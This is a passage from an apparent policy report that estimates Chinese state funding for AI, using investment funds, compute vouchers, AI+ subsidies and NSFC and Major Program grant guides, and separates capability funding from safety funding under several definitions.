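| China Internet Investment Fund | 30.1 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) paid in, of 100 billion planned | At least 36 of 100 companies |
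| China Mobile's industry fund | 26 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) | About 43 of 58 investments, counting robots and quantum computing |
| Beijing's AI and robotics fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) over 15 years | All, shared with robotics |
| Shenyang's AI fund | 1 billion yuan ($145 million) | All |

Big Fund III makes the most difference to any total. After its transfer to the AI fund, it has 284 billion yuan ($39 billion) left for semiconductors. Capability funding includes the chips that AI runs on, but phones, cars and factory machines use chips too, and the fund does not publish a split. If a tenth of the remainder supports AI, Big Fund III contributes 88 billion yuan, including the 60 billion it transferred to the AI fund. If half does, it contributes 202 billion. Without an assumption about the split, the range is 60 billion to 344 billion.

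GZERO Media reported that the state venture fund, which planners hope will eventually draw in nearly a trillion yuan, would invest in cutting-edge technology, "including" AI. The share for AI is not public, so a low estimate of state AI funding should count none of the fund's money.

Company counts give a rough guide to how much the internet regulator's and China Mobile's funds invested in AI. If every company received the same amount, AI companies would have received about 10.8 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) from the internet fund, or 36 percent of its paid-in capital, and about 19 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) from China Mobile's, or 74 percent of that fund. Real investments vary widely in size, and the China Mobile figure includes nine quantum-computing companies whose work may have little to do with AI.

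Provinces and cities also have many smaller funds. Guangdong has committed more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) through government funds, according to zhangxinyue. That figure may already include Shenzhen's 10 billion yuan fund, since Shenzhen is in Guangdong. Shanghai, where the national AI fund is based, also has its own funds for AI, chips and biomedicine.

Local funds need to be sorted before they are counted as AI funding, as a single week's news shows. Yao Yanan (2026), in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* ("This Week in Industry Funds"), reported on Shenyang's fund for robots and AI in manufacturing, which should be counted. A Shenzhen fund for AI, electronics and advanced equipment had a target of 2 billion yuan, but its first instalment was 600 million, and only part of that is for AI. Hunan's new fund for "intelligent" weighing instruments would turn up in a keyword search,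 though its main business is scales and sensors.

These funds do not include compute vouchers, which are local subsidies for renting computing power. The funds are also small compared with total investment in Chinese AI companies. Those companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) from all investors in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). That is five times the national AI fund's total capital.

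### Three counting errors

The commonest mistake is to add the national AI fund to Big Fund III. The sum looks like this:

344 billion + 60.06 billion = 404.06 billion yuan

Adding the AI fund's capital to Big Fund III's counts 60 billion yuan twice, because that money came from Big Fund III. Only the manager's 60 million yuan is new, so the combined total is 344.06 billion yuan. Double counting overstates it by 17 percent. The overstatement grows if the count also includes the stakes that the AI fund buys, because the 980 million yuan for DeepSeek would then be counted three times.

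Some reports also confuse currencies. They give the size of Big Fund III as 47.5 billion yuan, but it is 47.5 billion US dollars at the May 2024 exchange rate, about seven times as much. The yuan figure cannot be right, because the fund put 60 billion yuan into another fund. DeepSeek's valuation could also be misread. The headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) gives it in Singapore dollars, and it is about 51 billion in US dollars.

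The third error is to treat a fund's registered capital as one year's spending. The national AI fund has 13 years, so an even pace would be:

60.06 billion ÷ 13 = 4.6 billion yuan a year ($630 million)

On an annual basis, the fund is about a ninth the size of the NSFC, which has 41.86 billion yuan for 2026. Comparing the fund's full capital with that one-year budget makes the fund look 43 percent larger.

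Assuming an even pace of investment is only a convention, since investment funds usually buy in their early years and sell later. At that pace, the AI fund would have invested about 8 billion yuan in its first 21 months, compared with the 5.4 billion it is known to have paid. The fund has either invested more slowly than that or made large payments that are not public. For a comparison with safety grants in a particular year, disclosed payments give a low estimate and the even pace gives a reasonable middle one.

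### How much of the money is a subsidy

A fund's grant equivalent depends mainly on how much return the state gives up. Suppose private investors would want 12 percent a year for taking the same risk and waiting up to 13 years, while the state accepts 7 percent. On 60 billion yuan, the gap of five percentage points costs the state:

60 billion × 0.05 = 3 billion yuan a year ($410 million)

The fund's required return isn't public, so the five points are an assumption. The calculation also assumes that the fund has invested all its money, which it has not. The table shows how much both assumptions affect the result.

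| Return given up | Subsidy per year on 60 billion yuan | Subsidy per year on the disclosed 5.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.2 billion | 108 million |
| 5 points | 3 billion | 270 million |
| 10 points | 6 billion | 540 million |

If the fund invested 60 billion yuan on the first day and earned 7 percent a year over its 13-year life, it would end with about 145 billion. At 12 percent, it would end with about 262 billion. The difference of 117 billion, discounted to the first day at 12 percent, is worth about 27 billion yuan ($3.7 billion). On these assumptions, a little under half of the fund's capital is a subsidy.

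The DeepSeek investment probably had a much smaller grant equivalent. The AI fund paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28 percent, which values the company at about 350 billion yuan. In the same round, a fund backed by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent, a valuation of 350.88 billion, according to AsiaOne. The state therefore paid about the same price as a private investor, and if it expects the same return, the grant equivalent is close to zero.

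The same reasoning applies to the second round. Yang reports that demand for shares exceeded supply and that DeepSeek turned some investors away. Investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate, and some state investors stayed out because their own rules did not let them buy through such a vehicle. Private money would probably have replaced much of the state's 28.5 billion yuan if the state had not invested. The investment can therefore include almost no subsidy, even though it adds a lot to capability funding when counted at face value.

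Young chip designers and robot makers differ because private investors may be unwilling to wait for returns from them. The subsidy could be a large part of the price the fund pays for stakes in these companies, but those payments are mostly unpublished.

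## The AI+ initiative and subsidies for computing power

State investment funds buy shares in companies that make AI, while the central government's AI+ initiative aims to get the rest of the country to use AI. The initiative has no known budget of its own, so tracing its money means looking at other channels, mainly city subsidies for computing power. Seven local subsidy schemes support work ranging from self-driving cars to advertising, but none lists safety research as a purpose.

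### What the State Council asked for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, published on 26 August 2025, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and global cooperation. Its examples include crop breeding, medical diagnosis and government paperwork.

The State Council aims for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It did not specify whether this rate is a share of people, firms or devices, so nobody can work out from the targets what meeting them would cost.

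The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, coordinates the AI+ initiative, while ministries and local governments write their own plans. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other central bodies issued the plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The other seven include the internet regulator and the agency that oversees state-owned firms, but not the Ministry of Finance. Some local governments have set faster schedules. Chongqing's AI+ plan of December 2025 aims to pass the national target of 70 percent in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80 percent in 2027.

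The last of the State Council's 14 items covers safety. It calls for action against opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Research on these problems would mostly fall under the middle definition of safety research. The item doesn't mention loss of control or promise any research money.

The section on governance also calls for using AI in policing, disaster prevention and the management of online information, and funding for these uses counts as capability funding.

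### Following the money

The State Council asks for more fiscal support, long-term investment and government purchasing, without giving a sum. Central science spending is due to grow 10 percent in 2026, compared with 5.5 percent for central spending as a whole, according to Wang. Some of the increase may go to AI+, but the published total doesn't show how much.

Other central programmes probably pay for AI under different names. China's Ministry of Finance (2026) reports that in 2025 it began pilots in 26 more cities to upgrade manufacturing with new technology, and in 35 more to help smaller firms go digital.

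A total of state funding should therefore not list AI+ separately. It is safer to start with a local plan, find the measures that set funding amounts for it, and then identify the account the money comes from. If the total already includes that account, it also includes the AI+ money.

Shanghai's money is the easiest to follow. The city published a general plan, *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* ("Implementation Plan for Modelling Shanghai with AI"), in December 2024. Seven months later, its economic commission attached sums in *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* ("Measures to Further Expand the Use of AI"). It offered 600 million yuan ($82 million) in compute vouchers. A further 300 million would help pay for the use of other companies' models and 100 million for training data:

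600 million + 300 million + 100 million = 1 billion yuan ($137 million)

Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a “Nascent Industry”* (2026), which carries an article by reporters from the magazine Outlook Weekly, puts compute vouchers alone at 1 billion yuan a year. The reporters may have used "compute vouchers" to mean all three kinds of voucher, since the three together total that amount. A low estimate should use 600 million yuan and a high estimate 1 billion. Neither figure measures how much Shanghai paid out.

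Money with the AI+ label isn't necessarily new, because the State Council's 2025 text extended a programme that was already running. Shanghai's measures cited AI+ a month before that text appeared, and Hangzhou's AI measures cited it in July 2024, a year before Shanghai's.

In February 2025, an official in Shenzhen told reporters that the city and its districts would raise 4.5 billion yuan ($616 million) that year for AI subsidies, according to Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策* (2025) ("Shenzhen to Release Special Policy on Humanoid Robots"). The money would fund vouchers for computing, models and data, and support trials of AI in real settings.

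The city's budget is harder to use because it has no separate line for AI+ or vouchers. The Shenzhen Finance Bureau's *关于深圳市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算草案的报告* (2026) ("Report on the 2025 Budget and the Draft 2026 Budget") puts science spending at 37.03 billion yuan ($5.4 billion) for 2026, with 9.1 billion ($1.3 billion) for research and development funds.

Under the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) ("Application Guide for Training Vouchers"), the yearly total of the city's research and development funds limits how many vouchers the city can issue. Adding the vouchers to those funds would therefore count the same money twice.

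Even in these cities, several sums can't be traced:

- how Shenzhen divided the 4.5 billion yuan between vouchers and other subsidies, and how much of it reached companies;
- the money that Shanghai's districts add to the city's vouchers;
- government purchases of AI, which are part of ordinary departmental budgets;
- what state-owned firms spend on adopting AI in response to the initiative.

### Compute vouchers

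Most voucher schemes pay a percentage of the rent for AI computing up to a yearly cap. The percentage often depends on who is renting and what equipment they use. Wenzhou Municipal Government's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025) ("Policy Measures to Speed Up AI Innovation") sets the percentage three times as high for Chinese computing technology as for other technology. Beijing's city voucher rules for 2026 exclude equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using.

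Two schemes link vouchers to the registration of AI models and services with the authorities. The city of Beijing asks applicants for proof that their model is registered, and reserves one of four types of subsidy for models registered since the start of 2026. Zhuhai's draft measures of March 2025 offer a higher rate to firms that have registered an algorithm or a generative AI service. Neither scheme requires firms to use any of the subsidized computing for safety.

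The newest scheme, Jiangxi province's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* ("Measures for Compute and Data Vouchers"), took effect in August 2026. The province pays for the vouchers from its special funds for the digital economy and industrial development.

| Scheme | Who can apply | Share of rent paid | Cap per recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing E-Town | Firms, public institutions, social organisations | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan ($2.9 million) a year | 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year |
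| Beijing city | New research institutes; software, manufacturing and technology-service firms | Up to 10–50%, by type of project | 300,000 to 30 million yuan ($43,000 to $4.3 million) | Not given |
| Shanghai | Organisations developing or using large models and agents | Up to 30%; up to 100% for one year with district money | No general cap given | 600 million yuan ($82 million) |
| Shenzhen | Firms, universities, research institutes | Up to 50%; 60% for firms under a year old | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year | Not given |
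| Zhuhai (draft) | Firms | Up to 50%; 60% if registered | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year | Up to 500 million yuan ($68 million) |
| Wenzhou | Firms, universities, research institutes | Up to 30% for Chinese technology, 10% for other | 500,000 yuan ($68,000) a year | Not given |
| Jiangxi | Firms, universities, research institutes | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan ($145,000) a year | Fixed each year, sum not given |

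Only Beijing E-Town and Shanghai have usable totals. Together they come to 700 million yuan ($96 million) a year if Shanghai offers its 600 million annually, or 1.1 billion yuan ($159 million) using Outlook Weekly's figure. These sums exclude Zhuhai, whose measures were a draft. The national total is higher, since Shenzhen, Wenzhou and Jiangxi also subsidize computing power.

### A voucher from bill to payment

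The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (Beijing E-Town), in the south-east of the capital, publishes its full procedure for compute vouchers in *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) ("Guide to Compute Vouchers for the First Half of 2026"). Suppose a company in the zone trains a model between January and June 2026 and receives a bill for 12 million yuan ($1.7 million), of which 10 million is rent for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and 2 million is for storage and networking.

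1. The company pays the full bill. The provider must have no ownership or other ties to it.
2. It takes out the 2 million yuan for storage and networking, because the voucher covers only GPUs.
3. Between 31 August and 20 September, it applies online with the contract, tax invoices, proof of payment and a stamped statement of the computing it used. It also submits audited accounts.
4. One office checks that the application is complete. The zone's information technology bureau then reviews it, consults experts and has an outside auditor examine the accounts.
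5. The bureau sets the amount and publishes the names of the successful applicants. If nobody objects, it pays.

The most the company can receive is:

10 million × 0.30 = 3 million yuan ($435,000)

The refund lowers the company's computing bill from 12 million yuan to 9 million. The company must first pay the full bill and then wait months for the refund, which is easier for an established firm than for a small research group.

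The subsidy covers 30 percent of a company's yearly GPU rent, so the 20 million yuan cap takes effect when rent passes about 67 million yuan. Five companies at the cap would use up the zone's total of 100 million yuan. Jiangxi province lowers its subsidy rate if approved claims exceed the year's budget. If claims were 25 percent over budget, an equal cut for everyone would bring the rate down from 20 to 16 percent.

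Shenzhen's training vouchers cover up to half of a customer's computing bill, and the computing provider later claims that amount from the city, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) ("Guide to Redeeming Training Vouchers"). A list of payments would therefore show data-centre operators as the recipients, even when a university did the research. Because vouchers can go unused, the value issued is money committed, and only the value redeemed is money disbursed.

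### Cheaper electricity

Press reports describe local governments cutting electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. The rates, caps and yearly totals are unconfirmed, so a low estimate of capability funding should leave these discounts out.

The titles of the central plans are easy to misread. The AI+ plan for energy covers the use of AI by power and mining companies, not the supply of electricity to AI (CSET 2025). A later plan, the National Development and Reform Commission's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), covers both. Neither title justifies counting a whole energy programme as AI funding.

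Even a modest discount could be worth more than most vouchers. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts all year uses about 175 million kilowatt-hours. If a local government took 0.1 yuan off the price of each, the subsidy would be:

175 million × 0.1 = 17.5 million yuan a year ($2.5 million)

An electricity price counts as a subsidy only if it is below what similar customers pay. Power is cheaper in western China for everyone, so a data centre that moves there and pays the normal local price receives no subsidy. If a state power company grants a discount itself, the discount reduces the company's profit and may never appear in a government budget.

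### State computing centres and the move west

Cities also help build computing centres. Shanghai pays up to 10 percent of the cost of facilities that use Chinese technology. Its December 2024 plan aimed for 100 exaflops (100 billion billion calculations a second) of AI computing across the city by the end of 2025. Outlook Weekly reports that the city's platform for sharing computing between providers now connects 140 exaflops. Much of this capacity may belong to private companies, and neither figure measures state spending.

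Hangzhou subsidises the interest on loans for new computing centres that cost at least 50 million yuan ($6.9 million) and are part of the government's overall plan. The city pays up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest, but no more than half of the interest bill or 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) per company a year.

For example, a company that borrows 1 billion yuan ($139 million) at 3 percent owes 30 million yuan in interest in the first year. The subsidy of 1.5 percentage points would be 15 million yuan, but the cap limits it to 10 million. If a state bank makes the loan, counting it at face value adds 1 billion yuan to capability funding, although the city's subsidy that year is 1 percent of that. The bank may also subsidize the company by charging a low rate.

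Adding the cost of building state computing centres to the value of vouchers can also overstate what the state has spent. If a city builds a centre and then gives researchers vouchers to rent it, part of the voucher money returns to the state.

The national "East-West Compute Transfer" project builds data centres in the west, where land and power are cheap, to serve users near the coast. The State Council wants AI+ to make full use of the project's hubs but does not specify any funding for this. Under its computing plan of June 2026, for example, the city of Chongqing will draw on computing in Xinjiang, in the far north-west, and wants access to 100 exaflops by 2027. The plan encourages companies to help build the Xinjiang base on market terms. Much of the investment could therefore be private, and it would be a mistake to count all of it as state funding.

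The national AI fund can invest in computing power too, but its purchases of shares belong with the investment funds.

### Can safety researchers use the subsidies?

None of the seven voucher schemes names safety testing or alignment as an eligible purpose or sets money aside for either. No public computing centre is known to reserve capacity for safety research. Beijing comes closest to an exception, because some applicants there qualify through other official project lists, which could include safety work.

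Shanghai's latest call for applications is typical. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) ("Notice on Applications for 'Modelling Shanghai' Subsidies") lists 14 priority fields and industries, including robotics, finance, tourism and advertising. The notice includes *anquan* among the costs the vouchers don't cover, meaning security services that a cloud company sells along with its computing.

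Researchers can still qualify without a special category, but their chances depend on where they work and what they study. Most of the key safety groups are at universities, which can apply in Shenzhen, Wenzhou and Jiangxi. Beijing's city scheme is open only to certain firms and to "new-type" research institutes, which have more freedom than traditional ones. The Beijing scheme's largest subsidy, up to half the rent, is for institutes working on subjects such as robots, AI agents and models that simulate the physical world. An institute studying the safety of agents might qualify.

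Shenzhen's rules favour some kinds of safety research over others. They cover training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and running a model to check interim training results. A university group that rents 800,000 yuan ($110,000) of computing to train a model to be more honest could get up to 400,000 yuan off. A group that wants to test whether another developer's finished model helps with cyberattacks would probably get nothing, because it isn't training anything.

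Projects with a yearly computing bill below 500,000 yuan ($68,000) are also excluded. A project is ineligible if other public money already covers more than half the bill, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* ("Checklist for Training Vouchers"). This rule could exclude groups that rely on state grants.

Jiangxi's voucher scheme is the most open. Its rules don't require applicants to have a particular purpose, and renting 50,000 yuan ($7,200) of computing power is enough to reach the minimum payment at the full rate. A safety group there has the same right to a voucher as a company building a chatbot, although the province's cap is a tenth of Shenzhen's.

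Shanghai offers money for safety outside its vouchers. The July 2025 measures pay up to half the cost of shared platforms for purposes that include safety governance in frontier AI and testing, with a cap of 20 million yuan ($2.7 million). Whether such a platform meets the narrow definition of safety research or only the middle one depends on what it tests. The same measures offer up to 50 million yuan ($6.8 million) for a technology project and up to 500 million yuan ($68 million) over three to five years for a new AI research institute.

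Shanghai's support for AI in factories also includes a small amount for safety. The city's AI+ manufacturing measures of July 2026 offer up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for *anquan* products for industrial models and agents, and up to 20 million yuan for core technology. Companies that rent computing power to build industrial models can get up to 40 million yuan ($5.9 million), according to Yicai Global. These are limits for single projects, so they don't show how the city divides its total budget.

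Access to computing power may also matter for safety work at companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with Chinese developers who blamed American chip controls for leaving them too little computing power for safety testing. The developers want the controls lifted, so they have an interest in making this argument. Graylin also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which suggests that more computing power alone would not produce much more safety research.

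If lack of computing power is the obstacle, local governments could subsidize it at little cost. One percent of Shanghai's 600 million yuan in subsidies would be 6 million yuan ($820,000), enough to support 20 million yuan of rented computing at the city's 30 percent subsidy rate.

Voucher applications could also show how much subsidised computing already goes to safety. Shanghai asks applicants for a log of each computing task, with its name, the model's size and the number of chips. In the sample form, the applicant rented 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and used 88 percent of that time. Officials could sort these tasks into capability and safety work, but Shanghai is not known to have published such a breakdown. Without one, anyone estimating safety funding should leave the voucher money out of a low estimate and has to assume a share for a high one.

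## Research grants for AI capability and for AI safety

Research grants are easier to sort into capability and safety than subsidies for computing power are, because the state describes the research it wants before anyone applies. Capability and safety researchers also apply to the same funders on the same terms. Most of China's key safety groups rely on grants, so state support for safety research should be easiest to find among grants.

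The main AI guides for 2025 and 2026 contain no research direction on frontier AI safety (the narrow definition). One task, on detecting false scientific claims by AI models, clearly meets the middle definition, and several others might.

### The two funders

The NSFC's science fund for 2026 is 41.86 billion yuan ($6.1 billion), 6.09 percent more than it spent in 2025, according to CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026). Much of the money goes to projects that scientists propose themselves. Acharya and Arnold (2019) calculated in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* that the general programme, the main channel for these projects, took about 40 percent of NSFC spending in 2018.

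The NSFC also runs "major research plans" and publishes a guide each year to the directions it wants to fund under them. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists 17 plans, of which one is about AI methods and none is about AI safety.

The other funder is the National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI. Its office opened the year's first public round in June 2026 with *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* ("Application Guide for the First Public Projects of 2026"). The programme aims to make China's AI theory, technology and applications world-leading, and to establish fairly complete AI laws and ethical norms. A project can involve up to ten institutions, and applications closed on 16 July, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026).

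The Major Program guide gives no sum for any project, but it requires at least four yuan of matching money for each yuan from the central government. Counting a project's whole budget as a central grant would therefore overstate the grant at least fivefold. A project with a total budget of 50 million yuan ($7.2 million), for example, includes at most 10 million ($1.4 million) of central money. The rest can come from companies, universities or local governments, so some of it may also be state money.

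### What the NSFC's AI guides pay for

The NSFC's programme is called "Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods". The table classifies every direction in the NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) and in its 2026 guide. "Borderline" means a project could serve either capability or safety. The middle and wide definitions share a column because every row has the same result under both.

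| Year and research directions | Projects | Money per project | Narrow | Middle or wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: network designs; training data; AI methods for science | About 15, including the next row | 400,000 yuan ($55,000) | No | No |
| 2025: theory of deep learning; basic problems of large models | See above | 400,000 yuan ($55,000) | No | Borderline |
| 2025: explainable AI for chemical reactions; explainable diagnosis of rare diseases | About 6, including the next row | 3 million yuan ($411,000) | No | Borderline |
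| 2025: logical reasoning; 3D geometry; brain-inspired AI; humanlike learning; simulated scenarios; virtual cells; hardy proteins | See above | 3 million yuan ($411,000) | No | No |
| 2025: language model with separate memory and reasoning | 1 of about 3 | 8–12 million yuan ($1.1–1.6 million) | No | Borderline |
| 2025: structural materials; intelligent operating system | 2 of about 3 | 8–12 million yuan ($1.1–1.6 million) | No | No |
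| 2026: symmetry in networks; data platform run by agents; physics-based generation; scientific imaging; quantum calculations; fusion reactor design; hardy biological parts | About 5 | 2 million yuan ($290,000) | No | No |
| 2026: how deep networks behave in training | 1 of about 4 | 3–5 million yuan ($435,000–725,000) | No | Borderline |
| 2026: world models that obey physical laws | 1 of about 4 | 3–5 million yuan ($435,000–725,000) | No | Borderline |
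| 2026: disease pathology; aerospace engines | 2 of about 4 | 3–5 million yuan ($435,000–725,000) | No | No |

For the largest projects, the table assumes one award per direction, since the number of planned projects matches the number of directions. The planned totals are:

2025: (15 × 0.4 million) + (6 × 3 million) + (3 × 8 to 12 million) = 48 to 60 million yuan ($6.6–8.2 million)

2026: (5 × 2 million) + (4 × 3 to 5 million) = 22 to 30 million yuan ($3.2–4.3 million)

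The programme therefore shrank by about half. Part of the drop comes from shorter projects, since most of the 2025 money covers four years and all of the 2026 money covers three. Annual funding fell from 12.5–15.5 million yuan to 7.3–10 million, or by 35 to 41 percent. These figures exclude indirect costs, such as university overheads, which added about 18 percent to the NSFC's project funding in 2018.

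With every borderline project counted as capability, the low estimate of safety funding is zero in both years. For 2025, the high estimate includes two of the five small-project directions, or six projects if the NSFC spreads its awards evenly, plus both "explainable" projects and the language model:

(6 × 0.4 million) + (2 × 3 million) + 8 to 12 million = 16.4 to 20.4 million yuan ($2.2–2.8 million)

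The high estimate for 2026 is 6 to 10 million yuan ($0.9–1.4 million), which covers the projects on training and world models. In both years, roughly a third of the programme could qualify on the most generous reading, and none on the strictest.

### The Major Program's six tasks

The Major Program's first public round is about using AI for science. It has four directions: a system for scientific discovery, a data service, a computing service, and a "safe and trustworthy" service for scientific discovery. The six tasks under them run for two years.

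| Task | Projects | Narrow | Middle or wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents for nine scientific fields | Up to 18 | No | No |
| Data tools for ten disciplines | 10 | No | No |
| Data collection at major research facilities | Up to 10 | No | No |
| Storage for scientific computing | 1 | No | No |
| Programming framework for Chinese hardware | 1 | No | No |
| Detecting and repairing scientific hallucinations | 3 | No | Yes |

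Three of up to 43 projects, or about 7 percent, therefore count as safety research under the middle definition. Their share of the money could be quite different, because a storage system and a software toolkit are unlikely to cost the same. The state is funding the three teams to compete on the same task, in what the guide calls a horse race.

The winning teams must build tools that catch invented citations, contaminated data, reversed cause and effect, and infeasible experiments. The tools must detect at least 90 percent of fake citations and cut the average hallucination rate in core uses by at least 15 percent, without reducing the model's general capability. They must also deal with attackers who tamper with the outside tools an agent uses, and with errors that grow as agents pass work to each other.

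This is useful safety work, but it concerns errors in science, not loss of control or weapons. The guide requires the tools to handle at least ten "new types" of safety risk but does not name them. The programme's agents will work in chemistry, drug design and biological structure, so a team could choose to include dangerous requests in those fields. Such work would meet the narrow definition, but the guide does not require it.

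The six tasks are only part of the programme. The guide refers repeatedly to a lead institution that runs the main discovery system and will absorb the results, but that role isn't open to applicants in this round. The table therefore omits any state funding that institution receives for capability or safety.

### Hard cases

The title of the NSFC programme causes the largest classification problem. The Chinese word *kejieshi* (可解释) can mean "explainable" or "interpretable". CSET's translation of the 2025 guide uses "explainable", while NYU Shanghai uses "interpretable". The middle definition includes interpretability, so anyone classifying by title alone would count the entire programme as safety research.

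Some of the programme's work is relevant to AI safety, but the programme as a whole is not safety research. The 2025 guide lists poor robustness and poor explainability as basic problems the programme should solve, and better theory could eventually help people control AI systems. But the guide gives priority to new AI methods and their use in science, and describes the goal as supporting China's "dominant" position in international competition. Most of the research directions fit that description, and they include the design of fusion reactors and aerospace engines.

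The theory projects are closer to safety research. The NSFC wants researchers to explain "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, and "loss spikes", sudden jumps in a model's error during training. This work is partly about understanding what happens inside a model, but it is also meant to help train better ones. The 2026 project on training must produce a new design that outperforms the standard one used for language models. The 2025 language-model project also combines the two aims, with a study of why predicting the next word works so well and the training of a new model with at least 7 billion parameters.

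"Explainable" can also refer to something other than the AI. The 2025 chemistry direction uses explainable AI mainly to reveal how reactions work. The rare-disease direction is more clearly about explaining the AI, because a doctor needs to know why a model suggested a diagnosis.

The word "robustness" can also mislead a keyword search. One direction in the 2025 guide calls for more robust grids, meaning the geometric meshes that engineers use in physical simulations, so a search for the term would wrongly add a 3-million-yuan project to the safety total. "Alignment" is just as unreliable. It appears in the title of the Major Program's hallucination task, where it means making a model's answers agree with scientific mechanisms, not with what people intend.

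The Major Program's task on scientific agents requires a discovery system that can schedule, coordinate and run the agents safely. The agents must also succeed at 95 percent of their main tasks and triple research efficiency, so safe operation is one requirement of a capability project. Counting all 18 agent projects as safety research would raise the number of safety projects in the round from 3 to 21, nearly half of the total.

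A workable test for counting a project as safety research is whether the funding guide lists safety as a separate research task. The NSFC's world-model project meets this test. A world model predicts how a robot's surroundings will change, which lets the robot plan ahead. One of the project's four parts covers uncertainty, planning under risk limits and safe decisions, while the other three are mainly about making the model work. The high estimate is therefore generous in counting the whole project as safety. A quarter of the project's funding would be 0.75 to 1.25 million yuan ($109,000–181,000).

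The NSFC also plans to fund some relevant work outside its AI programme. Its 2026 plan for intelligent software has about 25 projects at 600,000 yuan ($87,000) and 12 at 2.8 million ($406,000), or 48.6 million yuan ($7 million) in total. One of the 13 directions for the larger projects is the formal verification of systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, which is stronger evidence than testing it on examples. This could help with safety, though companies also want reliable software for commercial reasons. The high estimate under the middle definition therefore includes 2.8 million yuan, assuming the NSFC funds one such project.

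### From the 2023 call to the 2026 guides

In January 2024, Sixth Tone reported that, according to Concordia AI, the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in safety research, either through NSFC grants or government plans. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding. He said many researchers relied on their own motivation and volunteered their time.

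One sign of change came in December 2023, when the state announced a grant programme for generative AI safety and evaluation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #7* led with government funding for safety and alignment research. The programme appears to be the NSFC one that took applications in January 2024. Its guide, *"生成式人工智能基础研究"专项项目申请指南* ("Application Guide for Special Projects in Basic Research on Generative AI"), includes both safety and evaluation.

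The call was tiny. The NSFC planned six projects at 500,000 yuan ($70,000) each, for one year:

6 × 500,000 = 3 million yuan ($420,000)

Only two of the six directions involve safety. One is the alignment of large models with human values and safety. The other is automatic evaluation, which covers harmlessness along with accuracy, usefulness and the handling of long documents. The remaining four are the mechanisms behind new abilities, efficient network designs, cheaper training and models for particular industries.

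If one project was funded in each direction, the alignment and evaluation projects together received 1 million yuan ($140,000), all of which meets the middle definition. If the project on new abilities also counts, the total is 1.5 million yuan ($210,000). Only the alignment project might meet the narrow definition. Under the guide, its methods should generalise well and withstand attack, which would matter for advanced systems, but the stated aim is harmless and effective applications.

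A 500,000-yuan grant is small for AI research. Shenzhen's training vouchers require a yearly computing bill of at least that much. A year later, the NSFC offered 8 to 12 million yuan, 16 to 24 times as much, for the language model with separate memory and reasoning.

| Guide | All money | Narrow | Middle or wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI call, December 2023 | 3 million yuan ($420,000) | 0–0.5 million yuan | 1–1.5 million yuan |
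| NSFC AI programme, 2025 | 48–60 million yuan ($6.6–8.2 million) | 0 | 0–20.4 million yuan |
| NSFC AI programme, 2026 | 22–30 million yuan ($3.2–4.3 million) | 0 | 0–10 million yuan |
| NSFC software programme, 2026 | 48.6 million yuan ($7 million) | 0 | 0–2.8 million yuan |
| Major Program, first public round of 2026 | Not given | 0 | 3 of up to 43 projects |

The call did not lead to regular funding for alignment in these programmes. Neither of the later NSFC AI guides has a direction on it, and both continue an older emphasis on science. According to its translators, NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) already gave prominence to medicine, biology, physics, materials and mathematics. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises an analysis by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, who saw the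 same emphasis in a recent NSFC call, along with modest sums per project and hopes of progress towards artificial general intelligence.

The Major Program's hallucination task is the clearest example of growth in safety grants since 2023. It has three teams and a two-year term, so it is probably much larger than the alignment project, but no funding amount has been published to confirm this. It is also further from the narrow definition of safety research, because it involves checking models' citations rather than aligning models with human values.

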